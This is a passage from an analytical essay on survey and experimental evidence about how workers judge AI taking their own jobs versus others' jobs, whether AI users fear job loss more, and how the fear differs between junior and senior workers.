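|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Office B | 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 10% | 20% | −10 points |

In both offices, most clerks think their jobs are safer than the average clerk's. In Office A these beliefs can all be true, because one colleague knows that her own job is at serious risk, which raises the average. In Office B no clerk sees her own risk as high enough to offset the others' low estimates, so their beliefs can't all be right. A poll that reported only how many people felt safer than average would make the two offices look much alike.

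The comparison has to be with similar workers, because a roofer who puts her own risk at 2% and the national average at 20% may be right about both. Even then, the test shows only that beliefs conflict, not which belief is wrong. If one in ten clerks in Office B's position eventually lost their job, the clerks would have judged their own risk correctly and overestimated their colleagues' risk.

None of the polls in this section collected both numbers. The Boston Fed came closest, but it didn't ask how large a cut workers expected, so its published figures don't show whether workers thought their own jobs were safer than others. If the 30% of education workers who expected layoffs or fewer jobs thought that one job in twenty would go, and the rest thought none would, the average forecast would be a 1.5% cut, which is consistent with only 2% being worried about their own job. If that 30% thought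 half the jobs would go, the average would be 15%, and workers would seem to think their own jobs were safer.

Answers about other kinds of confidence can look biased for the same reason. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports an Elon University survey in which 52% of adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures, while 40% of workers were extremely or very confident of controlling their own career path. These results are compatible because the confident workers are a minority. Even if they are right about themselves, most workers could still have little control.

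Both numbers would have to come from questions about the same cause of job loss and the same period, because people's estimates are not very consistent. The Economist's *AI drives record American pessimism about job security, surveys show* reports that the average person sees a 22% chance of losing their job in the next five years. American workers gave the New York Fed an average of 13% for a single year in 2024, which would compound to about 50% over five years. Hartley and colleagues' respondents gave an average of 20% for AI alone over two years. A researcher who took p from one of these surveys and q from another could find almost any bias.

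An online summary of The Economist's article wrongly describes the 22% as the share of Americans who believe they could lose their job. The figure is the average of the probabilities that workers gave for losing their own job. If every worker gave a 22% chance, the average would be 22% even though no one expected to lose their job.

Researchers have to compare people's forecasts with what happens to them to learn whether the forecasts are accurate as well as consistent. Little evidence of this kind exists so far, but a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans, conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2026, gives a rough idea of how many workers have already lost jobs to AI. For *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Dixon (2026) asked them whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, "such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". About 3% said yes. Twice as many said they had got a kind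 of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion that they believed was related to AI. Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, used college funds and runs a consultancy in responsible AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

Three per cent over about three and a half years is less than 1% a year. An average fear of 20% over two years looks far too high by comparison, so workers may be too pessimistic about their own jobs, even if they are more pessimistic about other people's.

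Dixon's figure could be too low or too high. The sample included only people with jobs, so it leaves out those who lost one to AI and haven't found another. But 3% is only about 38 people, and some of them may have blamed AI for a layoff that had other causes. Even twice that rate would be far below what workers fear. A bigger weakness is that the comparison sets past job losses against fears about the future, and AI was much less capable for most of the period Dixon asked about.

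## Experiments and paired questions about self and others

Poll questions about a person's own job usually differ from questions about jobs in general in other ways too. To isolate the effect of asking about "me" instead of "people", researchers have to keep everything else the same, either by asking the same people both versions or by giving each version to a random half of them. The few studies that have done this also come closer to measuring acceptance than most polls do, because their questions are about what people approve of or would prefer.

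### "Instead of yourself"

Yamamura and Ohtake asked matched questions in an online survey that Nikkei Research ran in Japan on 1–9 February 2024. Of the 5,133 participants, they analysed the 3,433 who had answered every question used in the analysis. Excluding the other third could have affected the results, since people with no opinion on generative AI probably skipped more questions.

Respondents rated 14 statements from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most positive. Eight of the statements concerned AI writing documents, either routine ones ("typical" in the questionnaire) or intellectual ones. These are the average ratings, with the rows in the order in which people saw them:

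| Statement | Routine documents | Intellectual documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates them | 3.56 | 3.08 |
| Misinformation may get in | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| AI may add content nobody asked for | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| AI creates them "instead of yourself" | 3.35 | 3.03 |

Adding "instead of yourself" lowered the rating by 0.21 for routine documents, about a fifth of a standard deviation. For intellectual documents, the rating fell by only 0.05, close to the smallest change detectable in a sample of this size. Perhaps people who were wary of AI writing anything intellectual were already thinking of work like their own, so the extra words added little.

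The questions are not perfectly matched. An introduction to all the statements had already explained that AI could write documents "on your behalf", so even the general version was partly about the respondent. The words "instead of yourself" also both bring in the respondent and rule out using AI as an aid. Someone who likes AI to write a first draft for her to revise could give the general statement a 5 and the personal one a 3, and she would give the same 3 if the statement were about her colleagues. A third version, such as "instead of office staff", would have separated the two effects.

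Everyone also saw the statements in the same order. Before reaching "instead of yourself", people had read four statements about misinformation and unrequested content, which may have lowered their rating. If so, we would expect their ratings for intellectual documents to fall too, but they barely did. These flaws bias the result in different directions, so the true effect of "yourself" could be larger or smaller than 0.21.

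All eight statements also concern documents, which are a small part of most jobs. The remaining six come closer to describing AI replacing humans, and people rated them much lower. Average ratings were 2.26 for AI handling confidential documents without human involvement, 2.67 for humans making only the final decisions, and 2.53 for AI making decisions on management and other matters. The idea that nobody needs to develop writing skills any more averaged 2.28, the same idea about foreign languages averaged 2.56, and the idea that humans need not learn at all once AI is as capable as they are averaged 2.19. Only about one person in ten rated most of these statements positively.

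### Which Japanese workers answered differently

Yamamura and Ohtake also compared groups of people, using an ordered logit model. The model assumes that each person has some underlying degree of approval, which depends on their characteristics, and that four thresholds divide it into the five ratings. The results take the form of elasticities. If p is the probability of giving a 5 and x is a characteristic, then

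elasticity = (mean of x ÷ mean of p) × (∂p/∂x).

This is easy to interpret for age. The elasticity of −0.43 for routine documents means that someone 1% older is about 0.43% less likely to give a 5. It is harder to interpret for occupations, because nobody can be 1% more of a teacher. Here x is 1 for teachers and 0 for everyone else, so its mean is just the share of teachers in the sample. That makes the elasticity tiny for any small group, however unusual its views. Dividing by the group's share, s, corrects for this:

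relative effect ≈ elasticity ÷ s.

Women made up 46% of the sample, and their elasticity for routine documents "instead of yourself" was −0.049. Dividing this by 0.46 gives −0.11, so women were roughly a tenth less likely than similar men to give a 5. For large effects, e^(elasticity ÷ s) − 1 is more accurate, where s is the group's share of the sample.

Yamamura and Ohtake's figures imply that their sample contained only about 20 medical workers, 50 teachers and 90 licensed professionals such as lawyers and accountants, compared with about 340 managers and 1,030 ordinary company employees. The paper gives each group's share of the sample, s, to only two decimal places, but the standard deviation of a yes-or-no characteristic is √(s(1 − s)), which allows a closer estimate.

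Converting the elasticities gives these approximate differences in the chance of a 5. Women are compared with men, and each occupation with the roughly 55% of respondents in none of the five occupations. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Group | Routine documents: general → "instead of yourself" | Intellectual documents: general → "instead of yourself" | AI should make management decisions | Humans need not learn |
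|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +2% → −10%\* | −23%\* → −28%\* | −40%\* | −36%\* |
| Managers | +4% → −3% | +23%\* → +19% | +11% | +40%\* |
| Ordinary employees | 0% → 0% | +10% → +12%\* | +27%\* | +47%\* |
| Teachers | −6% → −1% | −37% → −41% | −45%\* | −52%\* |
| Licensed professionals | −4% → −17% | −11% → +8% | −4% | +4% |
| Medical workers | +116%\* → +116%\* | +85%\* → +58%\* | +58% | −14% |

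Yamamura and Ohtake conclude that women don't mind other people using AI for routine documents but prefer to write their own. The evidence for this is thin. The difference between women and men is negligible in the general version of the statement and only just significant in the personal version. The conclusion depends on the change between the two versions, which Yamamura and Ohtake did not test and which is borderline significant judging by their standard errors. The statement about AI making management decisions doesn't mention the respondent, yet women were also much less keen on it than men, so most of their reluctance seems to have little to do with whose work it is.

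Age shows the opposite pattern. Older people were less positive about AI writing routine documents in general, but the age elasticity shrank from −0.43 to −0.24 and was no longer statistically significant when the documents were their own. They may be happy to have less paperwork. People with higher incomes and those who spent more time at a computer were more positive in both versions of the question, by almost the same amount.

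None of the five occupations became significantly less positive about routine documents when the statement mentioned "yourself". Yamamura and Ohtake had expected licensed professionals to be negative, since AI might replace accountants, for example. They found no significant difference, and suggest that lawyers feel safe because AI can't win clients' trust or gather evidence in the field. But 90 people are too few to establish that licensed professionals are no more negative than others. For routine documents "instead of yourself", the results are compatible with their being anywhere from 39% less likely to 12% more likely than others to give a 5.

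Medical workers look like the keenest group, about twice as likely as others to welcome AI for routine documents, including their own. Yamamura and Ohtake think AI already relieves medical workers of work in diagnostic imaging and testing. But the group has only about 20 people, so two or three enthusiasts could produce this result, and the usual significance tests are unreliable for groups that small. The paper's summary also overstates the evidence when it reports that medical workers disagree with AI replacing humans. On the statements about humans' role, there were too few answers from medical workers to distinguish them from anyone else's.

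Teachers objected to AI making decisions and to the idea that humans need not learn. Yamamura and Ohtake think teachers may fear for their jobs, and cite as support that teachers did not differ significantly from others in their views on AI writing documents in their place. That result is weak evidence either way, because schools don't employ teachers to write documents. If people no longer needed to learn, most teachers would be out of work, so the statement about learning is the survey item closest to a question about their own jobs. Teachers' answers fit self-interest quite well, but people who believe in learning are also more likely to become teachers.

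Managers were 45% more likely than others to give a 5 to AI handling confidential documents, but not significantly more likely to want it to make management decisions. Yamamura and Ohtake attribute this to managers knowing what AI can't do, but a desire to protect their own role would explain it just as well. The result may not need an explanation, since the gap between managers and ordinary employees on management decisions is small enough to be chance.

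Surprisingly, ordinary employees were more likely than others to agree strongly that AI should make decisions and that humans need not learn, and 42% more likely to give a 5 to routine documents that might contain misinformation. Yamamura and Ohtake infer that businesspeople care about efficiency more than learning, but careless answering could also explain the result. When hardly anyone sincerely agrees with a statement, a few people who tick 5 for every statement can make up a large part of those who appear to agree. A group with slightly more careless respondents would then appear much more likely to agree with the extreme statements but about average on the mild ones, which is the pattern among ordinary employees. Careless answering might also explain why people who spent more time on their smartphones were more tolerant of misinformation and less convinced that humans need to learn.

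### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Random assignment avoids the problem of question order because each person answers only one version. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) used it in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, where participants read about a firm that planned to replace some employees with either new workers or robots. According to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), some participants judged the plan as outsiders, while others imagined being an employee who was about to lose their job.

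*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the outsiders preferred the firm to hire new people, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job. Big Think reports similar figures, 62% and 37%, for a group of 300, presumably from another of the project's studies. It also says the same people answered both versions, which conflicts with Boston University's account. If 150 people answered each version, the 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

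Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-worth. People readily compare themselves with a person who gets their job and wonder why that person is better, but they don't compare themselves with a robot in the same way. Participants rated replacement by a robot as less of a threat to their identity than replacement by a human. In a study of 251 people, participants' anger, sadness and frustration followed the same pattern as their preferences.

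Participants also thought that robots were the greater threat to their economic future. A worker who loses her job to another person can look for a similar one elsewhere, but if a robot can do her job, other employers may soon stop needing her skills too. We can write the choice as a rule. Let c be the value a person places on somebody else getting the job, e the extra worry about her future if robots take it, and s the blow to her self-worth if a person does. She prefers the robot if

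s > c + e.

Outsiders feel c but hardly feel s or e, so they prefer a human replacement. When the job is their own, both s and e become real to them. If people cared only about their income, e would have raised the share preferring a human above the outsiders' 67%. Instead, it fell to 40%, so pride (s) must have outweighed money (e) for many participants. This is better evidence for the identity theory than the forecasting and image-sorting experiments, which could not separate self-worth from overconfidence or from a wish to impress an employer.

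Comparison with a rival may not be the only explanation, though. A firm that replaces an employee with another person has probably found fault with her work, while a firm that installs robots would have replaced anyone in her position. Participants may have reacted to what the decision implied about their performance. Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that the threat to self-worth was also smaller when the new employees relied on technology such as AI. Both explanations fit that result, because a newcomer whose advantage comes from a tool doesn't have to be more talented than the person she replaces.

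Imagining a job loss is different from experiencing one, so the responses of manufacturing workers and recently unemployed people also matter. In a survey of 296 manufacturing workers, a third expected technology to replace them soon, and workers still preferred robots to humans as their replacements. People who had recently lost their jobs showed the same effects, according to the Technical University of Munich.

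But the experiments don't show that people accept automation of their own job more than automation of other people's jobs. Participants had to choose between two ways of losing a job, and someone who chose replacement by a robot may find both unacceptable. To test whether people approve of the job loss itself, the experiments would need a third option in which the firm replaces nobody.

### Robots in 2019 and chatbots now

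Nobody seems to have directly replicated these experiments, which predate ChatGPT. Whether the result holds for generative AI probably depends on how easily people compare themselves with it. Research by Wang, Kim and Kim suggests that human-like features in robots, such as facial expressions, lead employees to compare themselves with the robots and feel less secure in their jobs. A chatbot has no face, but a translator can compare its writing with her own. If this comparison is easier than the one with a factory robot, s should be larger for AI than for robots, and the preference for a machine over a human should weaken.

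There is some evidence that AI can threaten identity by itself. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, a study of employees, describes the perceived risk of AI replacing one's occupation as a critical source of identity threat. This is consistent with Granulo and colleagues, who found only that a human replacement is worse.

AI also often takes over only part of a team's work, which their scenarios did not cover. Suppose Judith's agency gives all her contracts to Claude but keeps two other translators for its most demanding clients. She can still ask why the agency kept them instead of her. For someone in her position, being replaced by AI may hurt as much as being replaced by a person.

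Fuchs suggested that employee representatives may resist job losses from automation less than those from outsourcing, because automation threatens workers' self-worth less. Hollywood actors are at least a partial counterexample, since they went on strike largely over a proposal to use AI to scan their faces and bodies, as Yamamura and Ohtake mention. But few replacements are easier to compare with the original than a digital copy of an actor, so the strike may fit the self-worth theory better than it fits Fuchs's prediction.

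### How much money would make people give up work

In Granulo and colleagues' scenarios, losing a job presumably meant losing the pay too. To learn how much of people's attachment to a job is financial, we need to separate the two. Jacobs (2026) did this in *What is Work For?* by asking people what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

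The 7,106 respondents in the workforce received a series of hypothetical offers. The first was 60% of their current salary for life outside their job, with their benefits preserved, and it went up in steps of ten percentage points to 120%. The share who would quit rose as follows:

| Guaranteed income, as a share of salary | Workers who would quit |
|---|---|
| 80% | Just over half |
| 90% | About 65% |
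| 100% | About 75% |
| 120% | 80% |

Jacobs interprets the answers with a simple model. Let M be a worker's pay, N_W the non-financial value of working, N_NW the non-financial value of life without the job, and α the value of an extra dollar. The smallest income for which she would quit is

T\* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α.

If she works only for the money and would be no happier without the job, T\* equals her salary. If she loves the work, T\* is higher. But a worker who earns $60,000 and would quit for $48,000 would give up $12,000 a year to be free of her job. Most workers would accept 80% of their salary to quit, so their jobs seem to have negative non-financial value compared with what they would do instead, even though 81% were satisfied with them.

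Jacobs puts more emphasis on the fifth of workers who refused even 120%. The share was 16% in the United Kingdom, 18% in both the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India, where the online sample consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs. It was similar for low earners (21%) and high earners (22%), and only slightly higher for white-collar (21%) than blue-collar workers (17%). Attachment to work therefore doesn't seem to be limited to people with interesting, well-paid jobs.

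What people valued most about work made a larger but still modest difference. Of the workers who put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who put pay and benefits first. Among people who accepted an offer, the first group wanted only about two percentage points more of their salary, or $1,110 a year on a salary of $60,000. Including the refusers raises this gap to between five and six points in Jacobs's preferred statistical model.

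Workers who most valued status would quit for the smallest guaranteed income, an average of 74% of their salary. Granulo and colleagues' results might have led us to expect the opposite, since these workers presumably have the most pride to lose, but quitting on a guaranteed income need not hurt their pride. When asked separately what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, 55% of the status-driven workers said they would look for other work or start a business, while 79% of those who worked mainly for pay chose leisure or travel.

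Workers might refuse 120% for reasons other than love of the job. A worker who expects to be promoted might turn down an offer tied to her present salary. Jacobs argues that this can't be the main reason, because workers under 30 have the most pay rises ahead of them but settled for the least. Others may not have believed that the guarantee would last. The range and order of the offers probably also biased the results, because people who noticed that the offers kept rising had a reason to hold out for a better one, and anyone who would have quit for less than 60% had no way of showing it.

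People who thought AI was more likely to replace them within ten years would accept a lower income to quit. A rise of one standard deviation in this perceived threat was associated with a fall of 2.1 percentage points in the income demanded by workers motivated by pay, 3.4 points for those motivated by purpose and 4.0 points for those who valued the community at work. Jacobs points out that the cause is unclear, since pessimistic people might both fear AI and ask for less. But self-interest would produce the same result. If a worker on $60,000 sees a 30% chance that AI will push her into a job that pays $40,000, her expected income is $54,000, so a guaranteed $54,000 is as good as her present position. Someone who also loves her job stands to lose more than money, which could explain the larger falls among purpose-driven and community-minded workers.

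Jacobs's offers did not involve AI taking over the job. A worker who quits may assume that a colleague will take her place, and might feel differently if her employer planned to automate the job. The results therefore show how far money could make up for losing a job for any reason, but not whether people would approve of AI taking it over.

The survey also measured what people expect AI to do to them and to society. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, as in the American polls, but Danish and Indian workers thought the reverse. The tendency to feel safer than everyone else is therefore evidently not universal. The size of the gaps means little, because the two measures cover different topics, such as national politics in the questions about society and changes to one's own job in the personal ones.

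### When self-interest lowers acceptance

Whether self-interest makes workers less accepting of AI depends first on how much of their livelihood it would take, so a survey can detect self-interest only if its questions cover the work people do for a living. Describing AI as writing a routine document "instead of yourself" lowered approval only slightly, and writing such documents is a chore for most people. The teachers in Yamamura and Ohtake's study had no special objection to AI writing their paperwork, but they did object to a claim that, if true, would make teaching unnecessary.

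Acceptance also depends on whether workers would keep their income. Three-quarters of the workers in Jacobs's study would leave their jobs in exchange for their present salary, so if they oppose losing their jobs to AI, money is probably a large part of the reason. A credible guarantee of income should make many of them more accepting, though it would do less for the fifth who turned down more than their salary. But few employers or governments offer such a guarantee, and nearly all workers would have a self-interested reason to object if they would receive only ordinary unemployment benefits.

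People who feel threatened by AI may still become more willing to use it. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, showed workers in Japan and the United States data suggesting that generative AI might replace more jobs than they had thought. Japanese workers then became more willing to use it at work. American workers, especially the better educated, grew more pessimistic about future demand for labour but no more willing to use AI. Indeed Hiring Lab thinks the Japanese had more room to catch up, as only 31% of them used generative AI privately, against 69% of the Americans. Learning to use AI can be a sensible response to the fear of being replaced, even for a worker who wishes it had never been invented.

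Pride can conflict with financial self-interest, as it did in Granulo and colleagues' experiments, or reinforce it. A worker who is going to lose her job anyway may prefer to be replaced by a machine, even though that is worse for her prospects. If she could keep the job, her pride in doing it well and her need for the salary would both be reasons to oppose being replaced by a machine.

An experiment could separate concern about income from other reasons for opposing automation. It would ask translators whether an agency should automate a translator's job, randomly varying whether the job is their own or a stranger's and whether the pay continues. If income is the main concern, translators should approve less of automating their own job than a stranger's when the pay stops, but about equally when it continues. If they still objected more to losing their own job on full pay, the reason would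 have to be something the salary doesn't cover, such as pride, purpose or the company of colleagues.

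## Disagreement among workers in the same profession

Workers in the same profession, such as translators or teachers, disagree widely about AI, and a single figure for the profession doesn't show this. Most of the evidence on these disagreements is about what workers expect, especially whether they fear losing their jobs, rather than what they approve of. Surveys conflict on whether workers who use AI are more afraid than those who don't.

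### Are users more afraid?

Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for everyone else. The researchers asked non-users this question only in the last wave, so the two averages may cover different periods.

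Among users, ten extra hours of AI use a week was associated with 3.2 percentage points more fear. The comparison is between workers of similar age, sex, race and education in the same occupational group, so the figure can't simply reflect programmers using AI more than cooks do. But the groups are broad. Legal occupations, for example, include both lawyers and paralegals, who may have different reasons to worry. Hours of use also explain only a small part of the seven-point gap between users and non-users. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which would account for 1.6 points.

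Other surveys disagree about the direction:

| Survey | Who counts as a user | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Uses generative AI at work | Chance of losing one's job to it within two years | Users 25%, others 18% |
| Makridis | Uses AI several times a week or more, compared with a few times a month or year | Job elimination within five years | Frequent users more than twice as likely to fear it |
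| EIG | Uses AI at work or at home | Threat to one's career, opportunity or neutral | Non-users 18 points more likely to see a threat |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | Has ever used AI in their job | Concern about job security | Users 16%, non-users 23% |

The last row comes from *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries. Makridis found one exception to his result. AI use was not associated with more fear where management was well structured.

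### Why the surveys disagree

Hartley and colleagues ask how likely workers are to lose their jobs, while EIG asks whether AI is a threat or an opportunity for their careers. Suppose the translator Judith has two colleagues, Martin and Amira. Martin handles the agency's novels and never uses AI. He puts his chance of losing his job within two years at 3%, but he suspects that promotions will go to faster workers, so he would tell EIG that AI is a threat to his career. Amira uses Claude for all her work and has had two pay rises. She calls AI an opportunity, yet gives herself a 30% chance of losing her job to it. Amira is more fearful than Martin on Hartley and colleagues' question but less fearful on EIG's.

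The surveys also draw the line between users and non-users in different places. EIG counts people who use AI only at home as users, while Hartley and colleagues count them as non-users. In EIG's sample, 64% of workers used AI somewhere but only 36% used it for their job, so about 28% would switch groups. That can reverse the result even if everyone answers the same question, as these invented levels of worry show:

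| Group | Share of workers | See AI as a threat (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work | 36% | 26% |
| Use AI only at home | 28% | 8% |
| Don't use AI | 36% | 36% |

With EIG's definition, 18% of users and 36% of non-users see a threat, which matches the gap EIG found. With the other definition, the same answers give 26% of users and 24% of non-users. The example assumes that people who use AI only at home are much less worried than everyone else. That may be true of many of them, such as a nurse who plans meals with ChatGPT but has seen little of it on the ward. People who use AI at work are also more likely to have an employer that is reorganising around it. In Gallup's data, 23% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, compared with 18% of all employees.

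Neither explanation fits the public-sector survey, which asked about job security and about use at work. The mix of professions may matter more there. A third of the sample worked in education, where 83% had used AI, and education workers in the Boston Fed's American survey were among the least worried about their jobs. If those in the public-sector survey were similarly unworried, they would lower the average worry among AI users.

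How fearful people are also seems to depend on what they use AI for. Hartley and colleagues split users into a more fearful and a less fearful half. Of the less fearful, 48.5% used AI for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and for designing technology (18.9% against 12.9%). Hartley and colleagues think workers who get help with drafting see AI as an aid, while those who watch it do the core technical part of their job learn that it could replace them.

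That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison combines all occupations, and writing is the core of some jobs. Marketing agents and university teachers of health subjects are among the occupations that most often use AI for writing. The marketing agents who used AI put their chance of losing their job at 38%, and the health teachers at 4%. Each figure comes from fewer than 20 people, but the difference makes sense if writing is what a marketing agent sells and is mostly paperwork for a health teacher.

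Fear may also be lowest among people whom AI neither slows down nor greatly speeds up. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that Claude users whom AI had slowed down were more likely to describe a threat to their job than those whose speed hadn't changed. Among users whom AI had sped up, those with larger speed-ups were more likely to describe a threat. Some of the users who had slowed down were artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their own work but feared that it would take their customers. A survey that only compares users with non-users would miss this pattern. However, Anthropic had Claude infer both speed and threat from open-ended answers, so users who were worried but didn't mention it were counted as not worried.

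Pessimistic people may also avoid AI, in which case EIG's non-users would have been worried even if they had used it. EIG found that pessimistic beliefs, such as that good jobs are hard to find, predicted fear for one's career better than AI use did. It reports that these beliefs explain 45% of the concern, AI use about 38% and characteristics such as income about 17%. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the concern that the statistical model explains, which could be a small part of the total.

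Fear can also make people more eager to use AI, as it did with the Japanese workers in Indeed Hiring Lab's experiment. According to *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students who worried about being replaced took more AI courses and used AI more often. If workers react the same way, heavy users would be more afraid than light users even if using AI had taught them nothing about their job prospects.

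Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, found a similar result, with a similar weakness, in an older Pew survey of American workers from December 2022. Workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were more likely to expect one on themselves, by about 41 points among light users of AI and 51 points among heavy users. Ford concludes that experience makes the risk feel personal. But a "major impact" could be a good one, and the survey took place two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so "use" can hardly have meant generative AI.

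### Giving people AI to see whether they worry

In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using AI did not make people feel more at risk. In July 2023 the researchers gave participants three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to, so that differences between people who choose to use AI and those who don't would not skew the results.

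Participants were asked how likely they were to lose their job because they lacked technological skills, including to someone more skilled, and their answers varied with education and sex. Among those without a degree, 14% of the ChatGPT group thought this likely, compared with 6% of the control group. Among graduates, the figures were 8% and 11%. Women in the ChatGPT group were less likely to expect this than women in the control group (7% against 13%), while men were slightly more likely to (10% against 8%). The researchers compared many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But an average effect of zero could well hide opposite reactions from people who found the tool easy and people who saw that others would be better at it.

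The experiment is weak evidence about heavy AI use at work. It took about half an hour, all participants already had a ChatGPT account, and the tasks were general reading and writing, a kind of use associated with less fear in Hartley and colleagues' survey. A programmer who watches AI write her code for a month has a different experience. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* also notes that the study dates from mid-2023 and that people may feel more at risk as AI improves.

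A pilot in North Carolina comes closer to normal use. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports surveys of 124 employees of the state's transport department before and after eight weeks with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. The share concerned about "job/skills" rose from about 18% to 44%, if we combine the two groups for which the paper gives figures. Concerns about accuracy and privacy fell sharply.

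Some of the rise may not reflect fear of dismissal, because the category also covers worries about losing skills or relying too much on AI. The study also had no control group, so news about AI, rather than the tool, could have caused the rise. But colleagues held very different views after using the same tool for the same eight weeks. More people had concerns about jobs and skills, yet the share with no concerns at all also rose, from 18% to 39%. Two-fifths of the initial sceptics became more positive, and two-thirds of the employees who were keenest at the start became less positive. We would expect some of this movement anyway, because people with extreme scores the first time tend to score closer to the average the second time.

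In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026, those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, even though they expected it to take on more of their tasks within a year. Managers made up 23% of the sample, compared with 7% of American workers. A manager or business owner who delegates work to AI may keep the gains, whereas an employee who does so may be showing her employer how to manage without her. Delegation also differs from hours of use, since someone who hands over a whole task may spend less time with AI than someone who uses it to revise every paragraph.

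### Whether the fear is justified

If heavy users are afraid because they have seen what AI can do, their occupations should be the first to lose jobs. Hartley and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Their model is

y_ot = α_o + δ_t + β(D_o × Post_t) + ε_ot,

where y is an outcome such as job postings in occupation o and month t, D is the AI use that the occupation's exposure would predict, and Post is 1 from December 2022 onward. The terms α and δ remove permanent differences between occupations and changes that affect all of them. What remains, β, is how much further the outcome moved in more exposed occupations.

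For every ten points of extra predicted use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the monthly chance of an employed person becoming unemployed rose by 0.14 points, from a base of around 1.1%. Neither change was statistically significant. One alternative test, using Anthropic's exposure score, which draws on how people use Claude, did find a significant fall in postings of about 11%. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because firms that were already cutting costs may have pushed their staff to use AI, which would make AI appear to have caused the cuts.

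They conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out", but the evidence is less decisive. The method can test only whether workers in more exposed occupations are right to be more afraid than others, not whether an average fear of 20% is too high, because it removes any effect that AI had on all occupations equally. Workers in more exposed occupations gave an average of 21%, against 16% in less exposed ones, a difference of five points over two years. An extra 0.14 points a month adds up to about three points over two years, and the top of the confidence interval, 0.37 points a month, adds up to between eight and nine. If the two groups differ by around ten points in predicted use, the data are therefore compatible both with no extra job losses and with losses larger than the extra fear. The job postings also end in February 2025 and the unemployment figures in November 2025, while most respondents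 were forecasting the two years after that.

People Matters reports that in a Gallup survey of more than 23,000 American workers in February 2026, technology workers who used AI at least monthly had a predicted layoff risk of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less. This suggests that users may be safer than they think, but it doesn't show that using AI protects them. People who have lost a job may use AI less because they no longer have the work or the software licence.

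### Juniors and seniors

Comparisons of whole occupations can also miss changes within them. If firms hire fewer junior programmers and keep the senior ones, the total number of programmers may hardly change for years. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen substantially in occupations highly exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, with no such gap among experienced workers. But it also cites evidence that AI's link with the fall in junior hiring weakens once researchers account for remote work, since the occupations most exposed to AI are often those that people can do from home. Another study it cites found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates.

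Early-career workers are more worried than senior ones. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, they reported the largest share of work that AI could do and the most concern about losing their jobs. Anthropic's earlier study of 81,000 users also found that early-career workers were more fearful, and that fewer of them saw themselves as benefiting from AI. Among those who said who benefited from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. That study used Claude to infer career stage from clues such as mentions of homework, so some of the people counted as early-career workers were students.

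Software professionals describe the same divide. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 55 instances of insecurity about careers in software and 29 of AI as an opportunity. The worries centred on junior posts, partly because beginners used to gain experience by doing the simple work that AI now does. A senior developer who feels safe in her own job may therefore still oppose automating junior work, because she wonders who will replace her when she retires.

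*Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports an experiment with 1,435 managers at German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Whether managers thought AI could substitute for a worker depended on the worker's tasks rather than on junior status alone, and they saw less risk when the tasks were more complex. Juniors' greater fear of being replaced may therefore be an accurate judgement about simple tasks, and juniors who are given difficult work would have less reason for it.

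In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey of public-sector workers, 73% of supervisors were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with 60% of other staff. Supervisors were also more likely to have used AI (84% against 68%), and users were far more optimistic than non-users. This difference in use would account for about six points of the 13-point gap. National differences may explain some of the rest, because South Africans were both the most optimistic respondents and the most likely to be supervisors. Supervisors may also expect to direct the AI, while their staff expect to compete with it.

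Long experience protects people less when they have no employer. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) studied people in bridge employment, meaning jobs between a main career and full retirement. They felt devalued beside younger colleagues who worked faster with AI. One freelance writer used to earn four or five cents a word and now competes with younger writers who accept one cent. Older workers in Gallup's polls were less worried than younger ones about their own jobs, but employers value seniority, and a client who buys text by the word may not care about the writer's experience.

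### Specialism and who pays

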